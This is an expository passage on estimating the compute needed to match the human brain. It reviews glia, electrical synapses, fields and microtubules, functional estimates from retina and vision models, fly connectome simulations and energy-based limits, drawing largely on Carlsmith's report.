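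A rough calculation suggests this might take little compute. The human brain's volume is about 1.2 litres, or 1.2e9 cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide. Tracking 100 chemicals in every cube, ten times a second, at 10 FLOPs per update, would take about 1e13 FLOP/s. If every neuron also responds to all 100 chemicals, at one FLOP per chemical for each update, the responses add 1e14 FLOP/s. Both numbers are within the simple range. The estimate would be much higher if chemical differences over a few micrometres mattered.

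### Astrocytes

The strongest evidence that glia process information comes from astrocytes, star-shaped cells with fine branches that wrap around synapses and blood vessels. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that astrocytes in zebrafish add up evidence that the fish's actions aren't working, and then trigger a change in behaviour. So these cells do something the fish needs besides keeping neurons alive.

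The same example suggests that an astrocyte's contribution can be simple to compute, since keeping a running total of evidence takes about one addition for each new piece. Astrocytes may do more complicated things elsewhere. They aren't always slow or imprecise, since some respond within about 120 milliseconds of activity in nearby neurons, and they can detect signals at a single synapse. They also influence how synapses change. Human astrocytes are about three times as wide as those of rodents and have ten times as many main branches, which has led some researchers to suggest that astrocytes help explain human intelligence.

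The number of glia limits how much they are likely to add. The best counts now give about one glial cell per neuron, rather than the ten biologists used to assume, and only 20% to 40% of glia are astrocytes. If the average glial cell took as much compute as the average neuron, including all glia would about double the estimate.

An astrocyte might need more compute than a neuron because it touches so many synapses, about 2 million per human astrocyte by one estimate. That figure can't be typical unless many astrocytes share the same synapses, because 2e10 astrocytes would cover 4e16 synapses, at least 40 times as many as the brain has. And if each synapse sends signals to one astrocyte, a program could model this with roughly one extra addition per spike.

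Energy use also suggests that neurons do most of the brain's processing. Zhu and colleagues (2012) estimated that a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, and that neurons account for 96% of the energy used in the cortex's grey matter. If glia could do most of the processing with so little energy, we would expect evolution to have produced brains with many more of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because a process that uses little energy can still take a lot of compute to simulate.

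### Electrical synapses

Electrical synapses join cells through channels called gap junctions. Trenholm and colleagues (2013) found that neurons joined this way in the mouse retina detect the front edge of a moving object at nearly the same place whatever its speed.

Electrical synapses, or gap junctions, are faster than chemical synapses and connect particular cells, so the argument from speed doesn't apply to them. They also carry current continuously. Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith that a model can treat them as connections that need an update at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, an electrical synapse needs 1,000 times as many updates as a chemical synapse that receives one spike per second. The Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap also warns that gap junctions make a simulation much more demanding.

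Electrical synapses are rarer than chemical synapses, and the calculation for each one is simple. Finding the voltage difference between two cells, multiplying it by the conductance, adding the resulting current to one cell and subtracting it from the other takes four FLOPs. If every neuron had ten electrical synapses, each shared with another neuron, the brain would have 5e11 of them. Updating them all every millisecond would take 2e15 FLOP/s. This is more than the simple count needs at one FLOP per spike, but well below 1e17. Carlsmith was less sure about electrical synapses than about most other mechanisms, and Stephen Larson, an expert he consulted, thought they might produce nearly chaotic activity that is harder to model.

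### Electric fields and microtubules

Active neurons also create weak electric fields that can affect their neighbours. Chiang and colleagues (2019) cut a piece of hippocampus in two and found that a slow wave of activity could still cross the gap, where no synapse could carry it. The wave stopped when they cancelled the field.

It is still unclear whether these fields do anything useful in a healthy brain. In another experiment, the fields changed a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire. They could still influence when neurons fired, especially during slow rhythms. In a living brain, constant noise may mask such small effects.

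The compute needed to model the brain's electric fields depends on how finely a program has to map them. If it divides the brain into cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide and uses 100 FLOPs per cube every millisecond, the total is about 1e14 FLOP/s. With cubes one micrometre wide, the total rises to about 1e20 FLOP/s. A coarse map seems more likely to be enough, because the fields combine the activity of many neurons and act on whole groups of cells.

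Some of the highest published estimates count activity in microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. The Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap lists a 2006 estimate by Tuszynski of 1e28 FLOP/s, which treats each unit of a microtubule as a bit that can switch within nanoseconds. This implies about 1e19 units switching a billion times a second. Even if the molecules can change that fast, that is no reason to think the changes affect a neuron's output. Carlsmith left microtubules out, partly for lack of time and partly because he had the impression that neuroscientists don't give them a prominent role.

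### Slow processes with many parts

Much of the case against higher figures depends on the idea that slow processes need little compute. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and other crustaceans, thinks this is too simple. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), she believes researchers began treating fast and slow processes separately in part because early computers couldn't simulate both together.

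In a real nervous system, fast and slow processes constantly affect each other. A neuromodulator might take 200 milliseconds to alter a neuron's channels, after which the neuron responds differently to every input. A modeller could hold the slow variables fixed while calculating the fast ones, but this works only while the circuit is stable, and Marder says it never really is. Simplified models also have trouble with transitions. A model that replaces a neuron's eight types of channel with three may jump abruptly between patterns of activity, where a real animal would move smoothly from a walk to a run.

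This is a good argument against freezing the slow variables, but a program can still update them less often than the fast ones, each at its own rate, and use their latest values in the fast calculation. The roadmap's estimate for the metabolome is based on updating every concentration 10,000 times a second. If ten times a second is enough, the total falls from 1e25 to 1e22 FLOP/s.

Tracking every molecular concentration would still take an enormous amount of compute, because there are so many of them. Adam Marblestone, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, raised the possibility with Carlsmith that there might be enough of these processes to make up for their slowness. At ten updates a second and 10 FLOPs per update, 1e17 FLOP/s is enough for 1e15 slow variables, or 10,000 per neuron. The metabolome estimate has 10 million per neuron. The size of the increase therefore depends mostly on how many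 of these variables a model can combine or leave out without changing what the neuron does.

There is little direct evidence on how many computations a neuron's chemistry performs. In a 2014 review of the chemistry inside synapses, Bhalla suggested that chemical processes perform about 1e6 computations per second in each neuron. For 1e11 neurons, that is 1e17 per second, at the top of Carlsmith's range, though one of these computations may not equal one FLOP.

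Eric Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, was not convinced by any argument he had heard for a limit on how much information a neuron can store. If neurons do store far more than their synaptic strengths, a computer would need more memory, but it would need many more FLOP/s only if the stored information changed often or took a lot of computation to use.

Having many possible mechanisms raises the chance that at least one adds several orders of magnitude, but by less than if they were independent. If molecules at synapses do complicated processing that no simpler model can capture, the same is more likely to be true of dendrites. For the fairly brain-like type of model behind his median of 1e15, Carlsmith gives about a 20% chance that the requirement is between 1e17 and 1e21 FLOP/s. One of his main reasons is that synapses might undergo important changes every millisecond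 that no simpler model can capture.

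## Estimates from circuits and functions already reproduced

A forecaster can estimate the brain's compute by taking a program that already does the same job as a piece of the brain and dividing its FLOP/s by that piece's share of the brain. This is an attempt to avoid deciding which of the brain's parts matter, a question that counting the parts leaves open. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. He gives it less weight than the count of spikes and synapses, mainly because it is hard to say exactly what a piece of brain does and how closely a program matches it.

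### Moravec's retina estimate

The best-known estimate of this type comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who chose the retina, the thin layer of cells at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it better than almost any other neural circuit. It sends its results to the brain through about a million ganglion cells, each of which reports on one small patch of the image. Moravec treated each report as the detection of an edge or a movement. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection and that the retina processes about ten images per second:

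- Retina: 1e6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second
- Whole brain: 1e9 × 100,000 = 1e14 instructions per second

The factor of 100,000 is the brain's volume divided by the retina's. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled by the number of neurons, which gave only 1e13. He came to prefer volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are too different to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

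Carlsmith calculated brain-to-retina ratios of 1e3 to 1e6, depending on whether he compared mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's retina estimate of 1e9 therefore gives 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain. Some of this spread comes from poor data. Moravec gives the retina's weight as 0.02 grams, while Rahul Sarpeshkar gives 0.4 grams.

Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to huge changes in brightness, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps between points. Barak Pearlmutter expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate, so if the estimate is too low, its omission of these functions is a likely reason.

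### Networks that predict the retina's spikes

Newer models of the retina take far more compute. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the cells' responses at more than 0.7, and the retina's reliability limits the achievable correlation to about 0.8. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a two-layer network with memory on primate cells and captured about 80% of the variance that a model could explain.

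Carlsmith estimated the compute for both models and scaled it up with the same ratios he applied to Moravec's figure:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s per ganglion cell | FLOP/s for the retina | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detection | 1e3 | 1e9 | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network | 1e7 | 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e19 |
| Batty and colleagues' network | 1e8 | 1e14 | 1e17 to 1e20 |

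The figures per cell for the two networks are very uncertain. Most of the computation in Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network happens in its first layer, which processes the image for all the cells at once, so the network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s to predict one cell and only 2.24e10 to predict 2,500. The compute per cell could therefore be anywhere from 1e7 to 2e10 FLOP/s, depending on how many cells share the network. Carlsmith used the lowest value. For Batty and colleagues' network, he assigned all of the compute to a single cell because he didn't know how it would scale.

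Even so, the networks need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much compute per cell as Moravec allowed. Part of the gap may come from the functions he left out, but Carlsmith doubts that they could explain all of it. Another likely reason is that Moravec estimated the compute needed to find edges and movement in an image, while the networks have to predict when particular cells will fire, including any quirks of timing that the rest of the brain may ignore.

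A comparison with ordinary computer vision suggests that the networks use more compute than the retina's function requires. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network predicts the responses of its 2,500 cells to black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. With about half as much compute, an image classifier can process ten colour photographs a second, each with 60 times as many input values. It sorts them into 1,000 categories, which surely requires detecting edges.

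The networks could also be too small. Their training covered a narrow range of scenes, and neither adapts to changes in brightness. Carlsmith treats the networks as only weak evidence that the brain's compute is above 1e17.

### An image classifier and the visual cortex

The same classifier can serve as a starting point for estimating the compute needed to match the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient classifier from the time of Carlsmith's report, needs about 1e9 FLOP per image. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, its top five guesses include the right label 95% of the time, which is roughly human accuracy. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their speed takes about 1e10 FLOP/s.

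To get from there to a whole brain, Carlsmith needs two more numbers. One is the share of the brain's capacity that goes into this kind of recognition. The other is an allowance for everything people still did better than the classifier, such as coping with unusual photographs and telling apart far more than 1,000 kinds of object. The estimate is then:

whole-brain FLOP/s = 1e10 × allowance / share of the brain

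| Estimate | Share of the visual cortex | Share of the whole brain | Allowance | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3e16 to 3e17 |

The highest total is about 30,000 times the lowest, because the assumed share of the brain varies by a factor of about 300 and the allowance by a factor of about 100. Carlsmith says he made up the numbers for both. He also wonders whether the share means anything, and compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

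Recordings from monkeys offer a rough check on how much of V1, the first stage of the visual cortex, an image classifier reproduces. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded from 307 V1 neurons. The image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them, and an average of 28% in that half. A network trained to classify images could account for about half of this explained variation. Multiplying these figures (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5) gives 7% of the activity in V1. The high estimate assumes 1% of V1, so using 7% instead would lower it to between 5e15 and 5e16 FLOP/s.

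How well a network predicts neurons' activity is an unreliable measure of how much of their computation it reproduces. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (October 2026) described a test of leading models that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Differences appeared only when researchers used the models to design images that would make a monkey's neurons fire at chosen levels.

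Artificial neural networks also fall short of primate vision when processing video. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) compared a range of image and video networks with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. These neurons respond at first mainly to an object's appearance, and later to its motion, regardless of appearance. None of the networks reproduced this shift. Most of the video recognition networks also did badly when Kar disrupted an object's appearance but preserved its motion, a change that barely affected the performance of people or monkeys.

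These gaps are reasons for a larger allowance, and so is the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates and labels several objects in one image, uses about 300 times as much compute per image as EfficientNet-B2. Starting with that network and changing nothing else would raise every total in the table by two and a half orders of magnitude. But the visual cortex does much more than recognise objects, and a forecaster who adds functions to the program should also increase the share of the brain it replaces.

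Similar estimates based on other abilities are lower. Eric Drexler (2019) took a speech recogniser that needs 1e9 FLOP/s, assumed it does the work of at least 0.1% of the brain, and got 1e12 FLOP/s. He got 1e13 from a translation system that needs 1e11 FLOP/s and an assumed share of 1%. Ray Kurzweil (2005) reached 1e14 from a program that locates sounds. All three estimates depend on a guessed share of the brain as much as the estimate from vision does.

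The functional method therefore can't identify a specific figure between 1e12 and 1e17. It is slightly more useful for checking whether the simple count is far too low. To get well above 1e17 from EfficientNet-B2, a forecaster has to assume that the model needs a thousandfold improvement to match about 1% of V1. That is possible, but Carlsmith treats having to assume it as weak evidence that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 isn't much too low.

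### Simple neurons wired like a fly's brain

A more direct test of the simple count is to take a real circuit's wiring, use a simple model for each neuron, and see whether the circuit still works. Researchers can do this for a whole adult brain now that they have mapped the fruit fly's, which has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used identical integrate-and-fire neurons throughout. They took the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, and predicted from electron microscope images whether it excites or inhibits. Every neuron follows the same two equations, where v is its voltage, g is its current input, and the two time constants are 20 and 5 milliseconds:

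dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

When a neuron's voltage rises from its resting level of −52 millivolts to −45, it fires and adds to the g of every neuron it connects to. The team adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. By Izhikevich's figures for integrate-and-fire models, simulating 1e11 such neurons would take about 5e14 to 1.3e15 FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's median.

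The team mostly tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Switching on the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire every time. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

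They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether that segment moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types and was right about 10 of them. It had predicted no movement for the other 95 and was right about 91. Overall, 95% of its predictions were correct, but only 14 of the 106 types caused any movement, so always guessing "no" would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of those 14 with one false alarm.

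The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test, or 84% if this screen is excluded. Some predictions were new. For example, the model implied that a group of taste neurons that researchers had linked to salt attraction would discourage feeding, but would not stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, has since connected the model to a simulated body. The company's announcement, quoted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, puts the model's accuracy at 95%, which fits the screen but not the full set of tests.

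The model's errors might show that its neurons are too simple, though Shiu and colleagues mostly suspect other causes. The model wrongly predicted that activating one inhibitory cell type would have no effect, because its neurons are silent until something excites them, which left no activity to suppress. It also failed on a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Adding background activity and a few slow-acting chemicals would take little extra compute. But most of these tests measured only whether a neuron responds or a behaviour occurs, so a model could pass them and still get the precise timing wrong, as the team acknowledges.

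*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Many of its neurons don't produce spikes, so the team gave nearly all of the 45,669 model neurons a single voltage that leaks away over time. They fixed the pattern of 1.5 million connections from the wiring data. That left 734 unknown numbers, such as how fast each type of neuron responds. The team found values for these by training the network to judge motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

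The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and examined the ten that performed the task best. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark. The median prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32, and the best single model was correct for 30. The models also identified T4 and T5, the fly's two well-known families of motion detectors, and agreed with results from 26 earlier studies on many other points. Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the models predicted light and dark preferences well but not the directions of motion that cells prefer.

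One of their results shows that a model can perform a task while being wrong about what individual neurons do. In real flies, the T4c cells respond to upward motion. Some of the 50 trained versions got this right, some had T4c cells that preferred downward motion, and in others these cells had no preference. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the networks with the direction reversed judged motion almost as well as the realistic ones.

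Two other examples support the same conclusion. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit from the crustacean stomach and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. In locusts, a neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions seems to use the biophysics of its dendrites and cell body to compute logarithms and products. A program could do that arithmetic without simulating the cell.

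### Predicting activity in mice and monkeys

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mammal's brain, so models of the mammalian visual cortex usually learn from recorded activity. In 2025, Wang and colleagues published a large "foundation model" of the mouse visual cortex in *Nature*, trained on recordings from several mice watching videos. It could predict responses in new mice after a little extra training, and could also predict responses to kinds of image that were not in its training data. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help them understand how brains work. The size of these models, like that of the network fitted to the rat neuron, is a poor guide to the compute a brain needs.

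In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) modelled V4, an area in the middle of the macaque's visual system whose neurons respond to colours, textures and curves. They first built a large network that predicted these neurons' responses very well, then looked for much smaller networks that could do the same. The reduction was reported as 1,000-fold in a news article on the work (*Shrinking an AI Vision Model 1,000-Fold*). The small networks were simple enough for the team to work out how one of their model neurons detects dots. The team also greatly compressed models of V1 and the inferior temporal cortex, and they dispute the idea that predicting individual neurons takes a large network.

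The reduction is about as large as the ELM neuron's reduction for the rat cell. Nobody has shown that the retina networks can shrink as much. If they could, and their compute fell in proportion, the estimates would drop from 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s to between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. But compute may fall proportionally less than the number of parameters, because a convolutional network uses each parameter many times per image. Using a separate small network for each neuron also gives up the sharing between cells that kept the large retina network's compute per cell low.

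### The worm that nobody can simulate

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Yet in 2020, Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to build a digital worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. This suggests that simple model neurons and a wiring diagram are not enough to simulate it.

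A shortage of compute can't explain this. The network that Beniaguev and colleagues fitted to a rat neuron takes 1e10 FLOP/s. Even at that rate per neuron, 302 neurons would take 3e12 FLOP/s, or 3% of what a single V100 can perform.

The main obstacle is missing information. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds to its inputs. It also omits signals that travel outside synapses, which seem to matter a lot in the worm. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments in which the wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread through the worm's nervous system. One response is to fit the unknown numbers to recordings. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* mentions whole-brain models of the worm that do this by combining anatomy with neural data.

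The worm's failure and the fly's success are less contradictory than they look, because the worm experiments were a harder test. They measured how signals spread through the whole nervous system, while the fly models did well on particular pathways. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding because its sensory inputs and motor outputs were already well known, and they expect their model to do badly in circuits that rely heavily on neuromodulators.

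### Whether the easy circuits came first

Larson also warned Carlsmith about a selection effect. Researchers publish simple models of the circuits that such models can explain, and the remaining circuits may have no such model because simple neurons can't reproduce them. In that case, the successes are weak evidence about the rest of the brain.

Carlsmith thinks a lack of data is another plausible explanation for the pattern. Most of the successes are in circuits close to the senses or muscles, where researchers can control the inputs and measure the outputs. Deep in the cortex, they often don't know what a neuron's inputs mean or what its output is for, so models could fail there even if the neurons were no harder to compute. The worm supports this explanation, because modellers still lack the measurements they need even though its nervous system is tiny.

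The selection effect is more serious for dendrites. Lappalainen and colleagues could give most of their neurons a single voltage because neurons in this part of the fly's brain are small. A single voltage is most likely to fail for the large pyramidal cells of the human cortex, and modeling a fly circuit can't show whether it does. The fly model includes one very large neuron, CT1, which spans the whole visual system. One voltage was not enough for it, so the team gave it a separate compartment for each column of the visual field in each of two regions, about 1,400 in total. Each compartment is as simple as one of the model's other neurons, and together they add only about 3% to the number of units in the network.

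## What the brain's energy use allows

The human brain uses about 20 watts, which is far easier to measure than the contribution of a dendrite or an ion channel. Forecasters have used this figure to estimate how much power limits the firing rate of neurons, and how much computation the laws of physics allow at 20 watts.

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). This energy use changes little with what a person is doing, and a task often adds less than 5% to the resting level, according to *The restless brain*. Energy limits calculated for a resting brain therefore roughly apply to one that is thinking hard.

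### The cost of one spike

Cells get most of their energy from ATP, a molecule that releases energy when it splits. After a neuron spikes, pumps use ATP to return the ions that crossed its membrane. The cells that the spike reaches also have to pump out ions.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up this energy use for rodents. They attributed 47% of the energy to spikes, 34% to the effects of glutamate on receiving neurons, 13% to maintaining resting voltages and 3% to recycling glutamate. They assumed that neurons fire four times a second on average.

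Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted this budget to humans, whose cortical neurons have longer axons and dendrites. He estimated that an average neuron makes 17,500 synapses and that half of them fail to transmit any given spike. On these estimates, one spike uses 2.4e9 molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. About 52% of this goes to currents in the receiving neurons and 33% to sending the spike along the axon.

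He then worked out how many spikes the human neocortex can afford, starting with measurements of how much glucose it uses:

- Total supply: 3.4e21 ATP per minute
- Available to the ion pumps, about half: 1.7e21
- Needed to maintain the resting voltages of neurons and glia: 1.3e21
- Left for spikes: 3.9e20

Dividing the last figure by 60 seconds, 1.9e10 neurons and the 2.2e9 ATP that the pumps use per spike gives 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one spike every six seconds.

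This result is sensitive to errors because it depends on the difference between two large numbers. If the pumps receive 40% of the energy instead of half, the average falls to 0.02 spikes per second, and if they receive 60%, it rises to 0.30. When Lennie chose fairly extreme values for several inputs at once, all of them in the direction that allows more spikes, he got 0.94 spikes per second.

Much higher average firing rates seem impossible. By Lennie's main estimate, if cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At 100 spikes per second, the cortex would need 79 times its usual energy supply. Individual neurons can still fire quickly, but only a small fraction can do so at once. If a strong signal is ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, about one cortical neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, provided the others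 are silent.

With 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, average firing rates of 0.16 and 0.94 spikes per second give about 2.6e13 and 1.5e14 spikes through synapses per second. Both are in the lower half of Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15, though his range is for the whole brain.

Maintaining resting voltages takes more of the cortex's energy than spiking does. In Lennie's budget, this takes 28% in neurons and 10% in glia, while reversing the ion flows caused by spikes takes 13%. Carlsmith counts this 13% twice, as "reversing ion fluxes" and as "spiking". Without the double counting, ordinary signalling by neurons takes about 41% of the energy, not more than half.

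Carlsmith used the higher total to argue roughly that learning less than doubles the compute needed for signalling, since less than half of the energy is left for everything besides signalling. This assumes that compute is proportional to energy. With the corrected share, the multiplier could be as high as 2.4, which hardly changes the estimate. Much of the remaining energy also goes to upkeep. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) found that cells in slices of juvenile rat brain used a lot of energy to rebuild their internal skeletons and make lipids.

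### What later measurements changed

Later estimates assign less energy to spikes and a relatively larger share to synapses. Attwell and Laughlin had based their estimate of a spike's energy use on the squid giant axon, which *Synapses* (2022) describes as less efficient than vertebrate axons. In a squid axon, sodium and potassium channels are open together for longer, so more of the ion flow is wasted. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025) reports measurements showing that only about 25% more sodium enters during a spike than the theoretical minimum. It also suggests that earlier budgets underestimated the energy used to recycle the packets that hold neurotransmitter.

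*The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* estimates that a rodent neuron needs 3.84e8 ATP molecules to produce a spike and send it down the axon. That estimate has since fallen to about 1.19e8, the figure given in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* describes a revised budget in which about 50% of the energy goes to currents in receiving neurons, 22% to spikes and 20% to maintaining resting voltages.

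These corrections don't raise the firing rate that the brain's energy supply allows by much. If we apply the same proportional reduction to the energy needed to carry a spike through Lennie's human neuron, his average rises from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second. Even if carrying the spike took no energy, the average would be only about 0.27, because the currents at synapses would still use as much energy as before.

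The human figures still depend on scaling up from rodents. Lennie assumed that individual synapses are the same in rodents and humans, but Aizenbud and colleagues' work on human neurons indicates that human synapses pass more current. Each spike would then use more energy, which would lower the firing rate the brain can sustain. Electrode recordings from people, with baseline averages of up to 4 spikes per second, suggest a higher rate instead. By Lennie's estimate of the energy used per spike, an average of 4 spikes per second would take about four times the cortex's normal energy. Either the recordings are strongly biased towards busy cells, or the energy budget still overstates how much energy a spike uses, or both.

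### Computing and communicating

The brain uses only some of its signaling energy for computation. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) separated computation from communication. They defined computation as a neuron combining its inputs and reaching the point of firing. Communication includes sending the spike along the axon and releasing neurotransmitter. By this definition, the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication.

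The ratio between communication and computation energy depends on how each is defined, since someone who thinks synapses compute as they release neurotransmitter would count some of the communication energy as computation. But computers also use much more energy to move data than to do arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much. The paper proposes that artificial networks could use active dendrites to save energy on communication. Real dendrites may save the brain energy in the same way.

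Lennie's figures suggest that brief dendritic spikes don't use most of the brain's energy, even though dendrites in moving rats produce several times as many spikes as cell bodies do. Spreading through all of a neuron's dendrites accounts for only 6% of the energy used by a spike from the cell body. If every branch produced ten brief spikes each time the cell fired, and each set of spikes across the branches used this much energy, they would add about 60%. NMDA spikes last much longer and could use considerably more, so dendritic spikes might still dominate. But the more energy dendritic spikes use, the less is left for ordinary ones. An extra 60% per spike would lower Lennie's average firing rate to about 0.1 spikes per second.

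Because the brain uses so much of its energy for communication, some researchers have estimated its compute from the rate at which it moves information. Paul Christiano roughly estimated that the brain sends 1e11 bytes per second over short distances and 1e9 over long ones, compared with 1e12 and 3e11 for a V100 chip. If the brain compares no better with the V100 in computation than in communication, it needs at most the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s. Comparing memory gives a very different result, because storing the brain's synaptic weights would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. AI Impacts used the ratio of communication to computation in supercomputers to estimate 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith puts little weight on any of these estimates, which he didn't investigate closely.

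### The Landauer limit

Erasing information also requires a minimum amount of energy. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin). Erasing the bit forces it into one known state, which reduces its entropy to zero. Total entropy can't decrease, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this requires releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings, a minimum known as the Landauer limit.

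The brain gives off its heat to the blood and skull at about 310 kelvin, so:

- Least energy per erased bit: 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 = about 3.0e-21 joules
- Most erasures on 20 watts: 20 / 3.0e-21 = about 6.7e21 bits per second

To turn this into FLOP/s, we need to know how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary operation takes two 8-bit numbers and leaves one, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the computer saves an input. The intermediate steps usually erase many more. The most efficient current multiplier design that Carlsmith cites erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers. Real chips erase roughly one bit each time a transistor switches, and an 8-bit digital multiplication uses about 3,000 transistors.

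| How the computer works | Bits erased per operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Erases only what the 8-bit result can't preserve | 8 | about 1e21 |
| Uses an efficient current multiplier design | 512 | about 1e19 |
| Switches 3,000 transistors once each | 3,000 | about 2e18 |

Carlsmith gives little weight to the limits based on digital multipliers, because an analog circuit can do the same multiplication with four to eight transistors and the brain could have similarly efficient methods. He also counts all 20 watts the brain uses, although perhaps 40% of that energy goes to upkeep. Correcting for this would reduce the totals by less than half.

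### Why the limit is not a strict ceiling

The table gives the most that a computer could do on the brain's power if it used ordinary operations. Such a computer might need more compute than that to match the brain, since the brain may not work by ordinary operations.

As with glia, a process that uses little energy can still take a lot of compute to simulate. Molecules in a glass of water at room temperature collide constantly without using up any energy, but simulating each one would take an enormous amount of compute. If the brain relied on a process like this in a way no simpler model could capture, matching the brain could take far more than 1e21 FLOP/s.

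A computation can also be difficult even if, in principle, it doesn't have to erase any information. Factoring RSA-240, a product of two primes, is an example. The product has only one pair of prime factors, so the factors contain the same information as the product.

A computer can do any computation in reversible steps, meaning steps that keep enough information to recover their inputs. It must store intermediate results and later run some steps backwards to clear them, but this seems to take only modest extra time and circuitry. In *Mike Frank on reversible computing*, an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, Frank says the hardware must also be almost reversible in the thermodynamic sense, so that it gives off very little heat. Engineers are still far from building useful machines like this.

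### Why experts expect a much lower figure

Most of the experts who discussed this limit with Carlsmith thought the brain's tasks require fewer FLOPs than the number of bits its energy use would let it erase, probably by several orders of magnitude. The physicist Jared Kaplan expected a typical useful operation to erase about one bit, because one can do few complicated things with a single bit before discarding it. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that perception discards a huge amount of information. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain may only need to decide whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right.

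These arguments make it likely that the brain erases a lot of information, but they don't show how many FLOPs each erasure is worth. Carlsmith found the arguments about the brain's hardware stronger. A cortical spike releases 1e10 to 1e11 kT of energy, and the physicist David Wolpert described it as complicated machinery for transmitting a single bit. Levy and Calvert found that a neuron's computation was about 1e8 times less efficient than the theoretical best.

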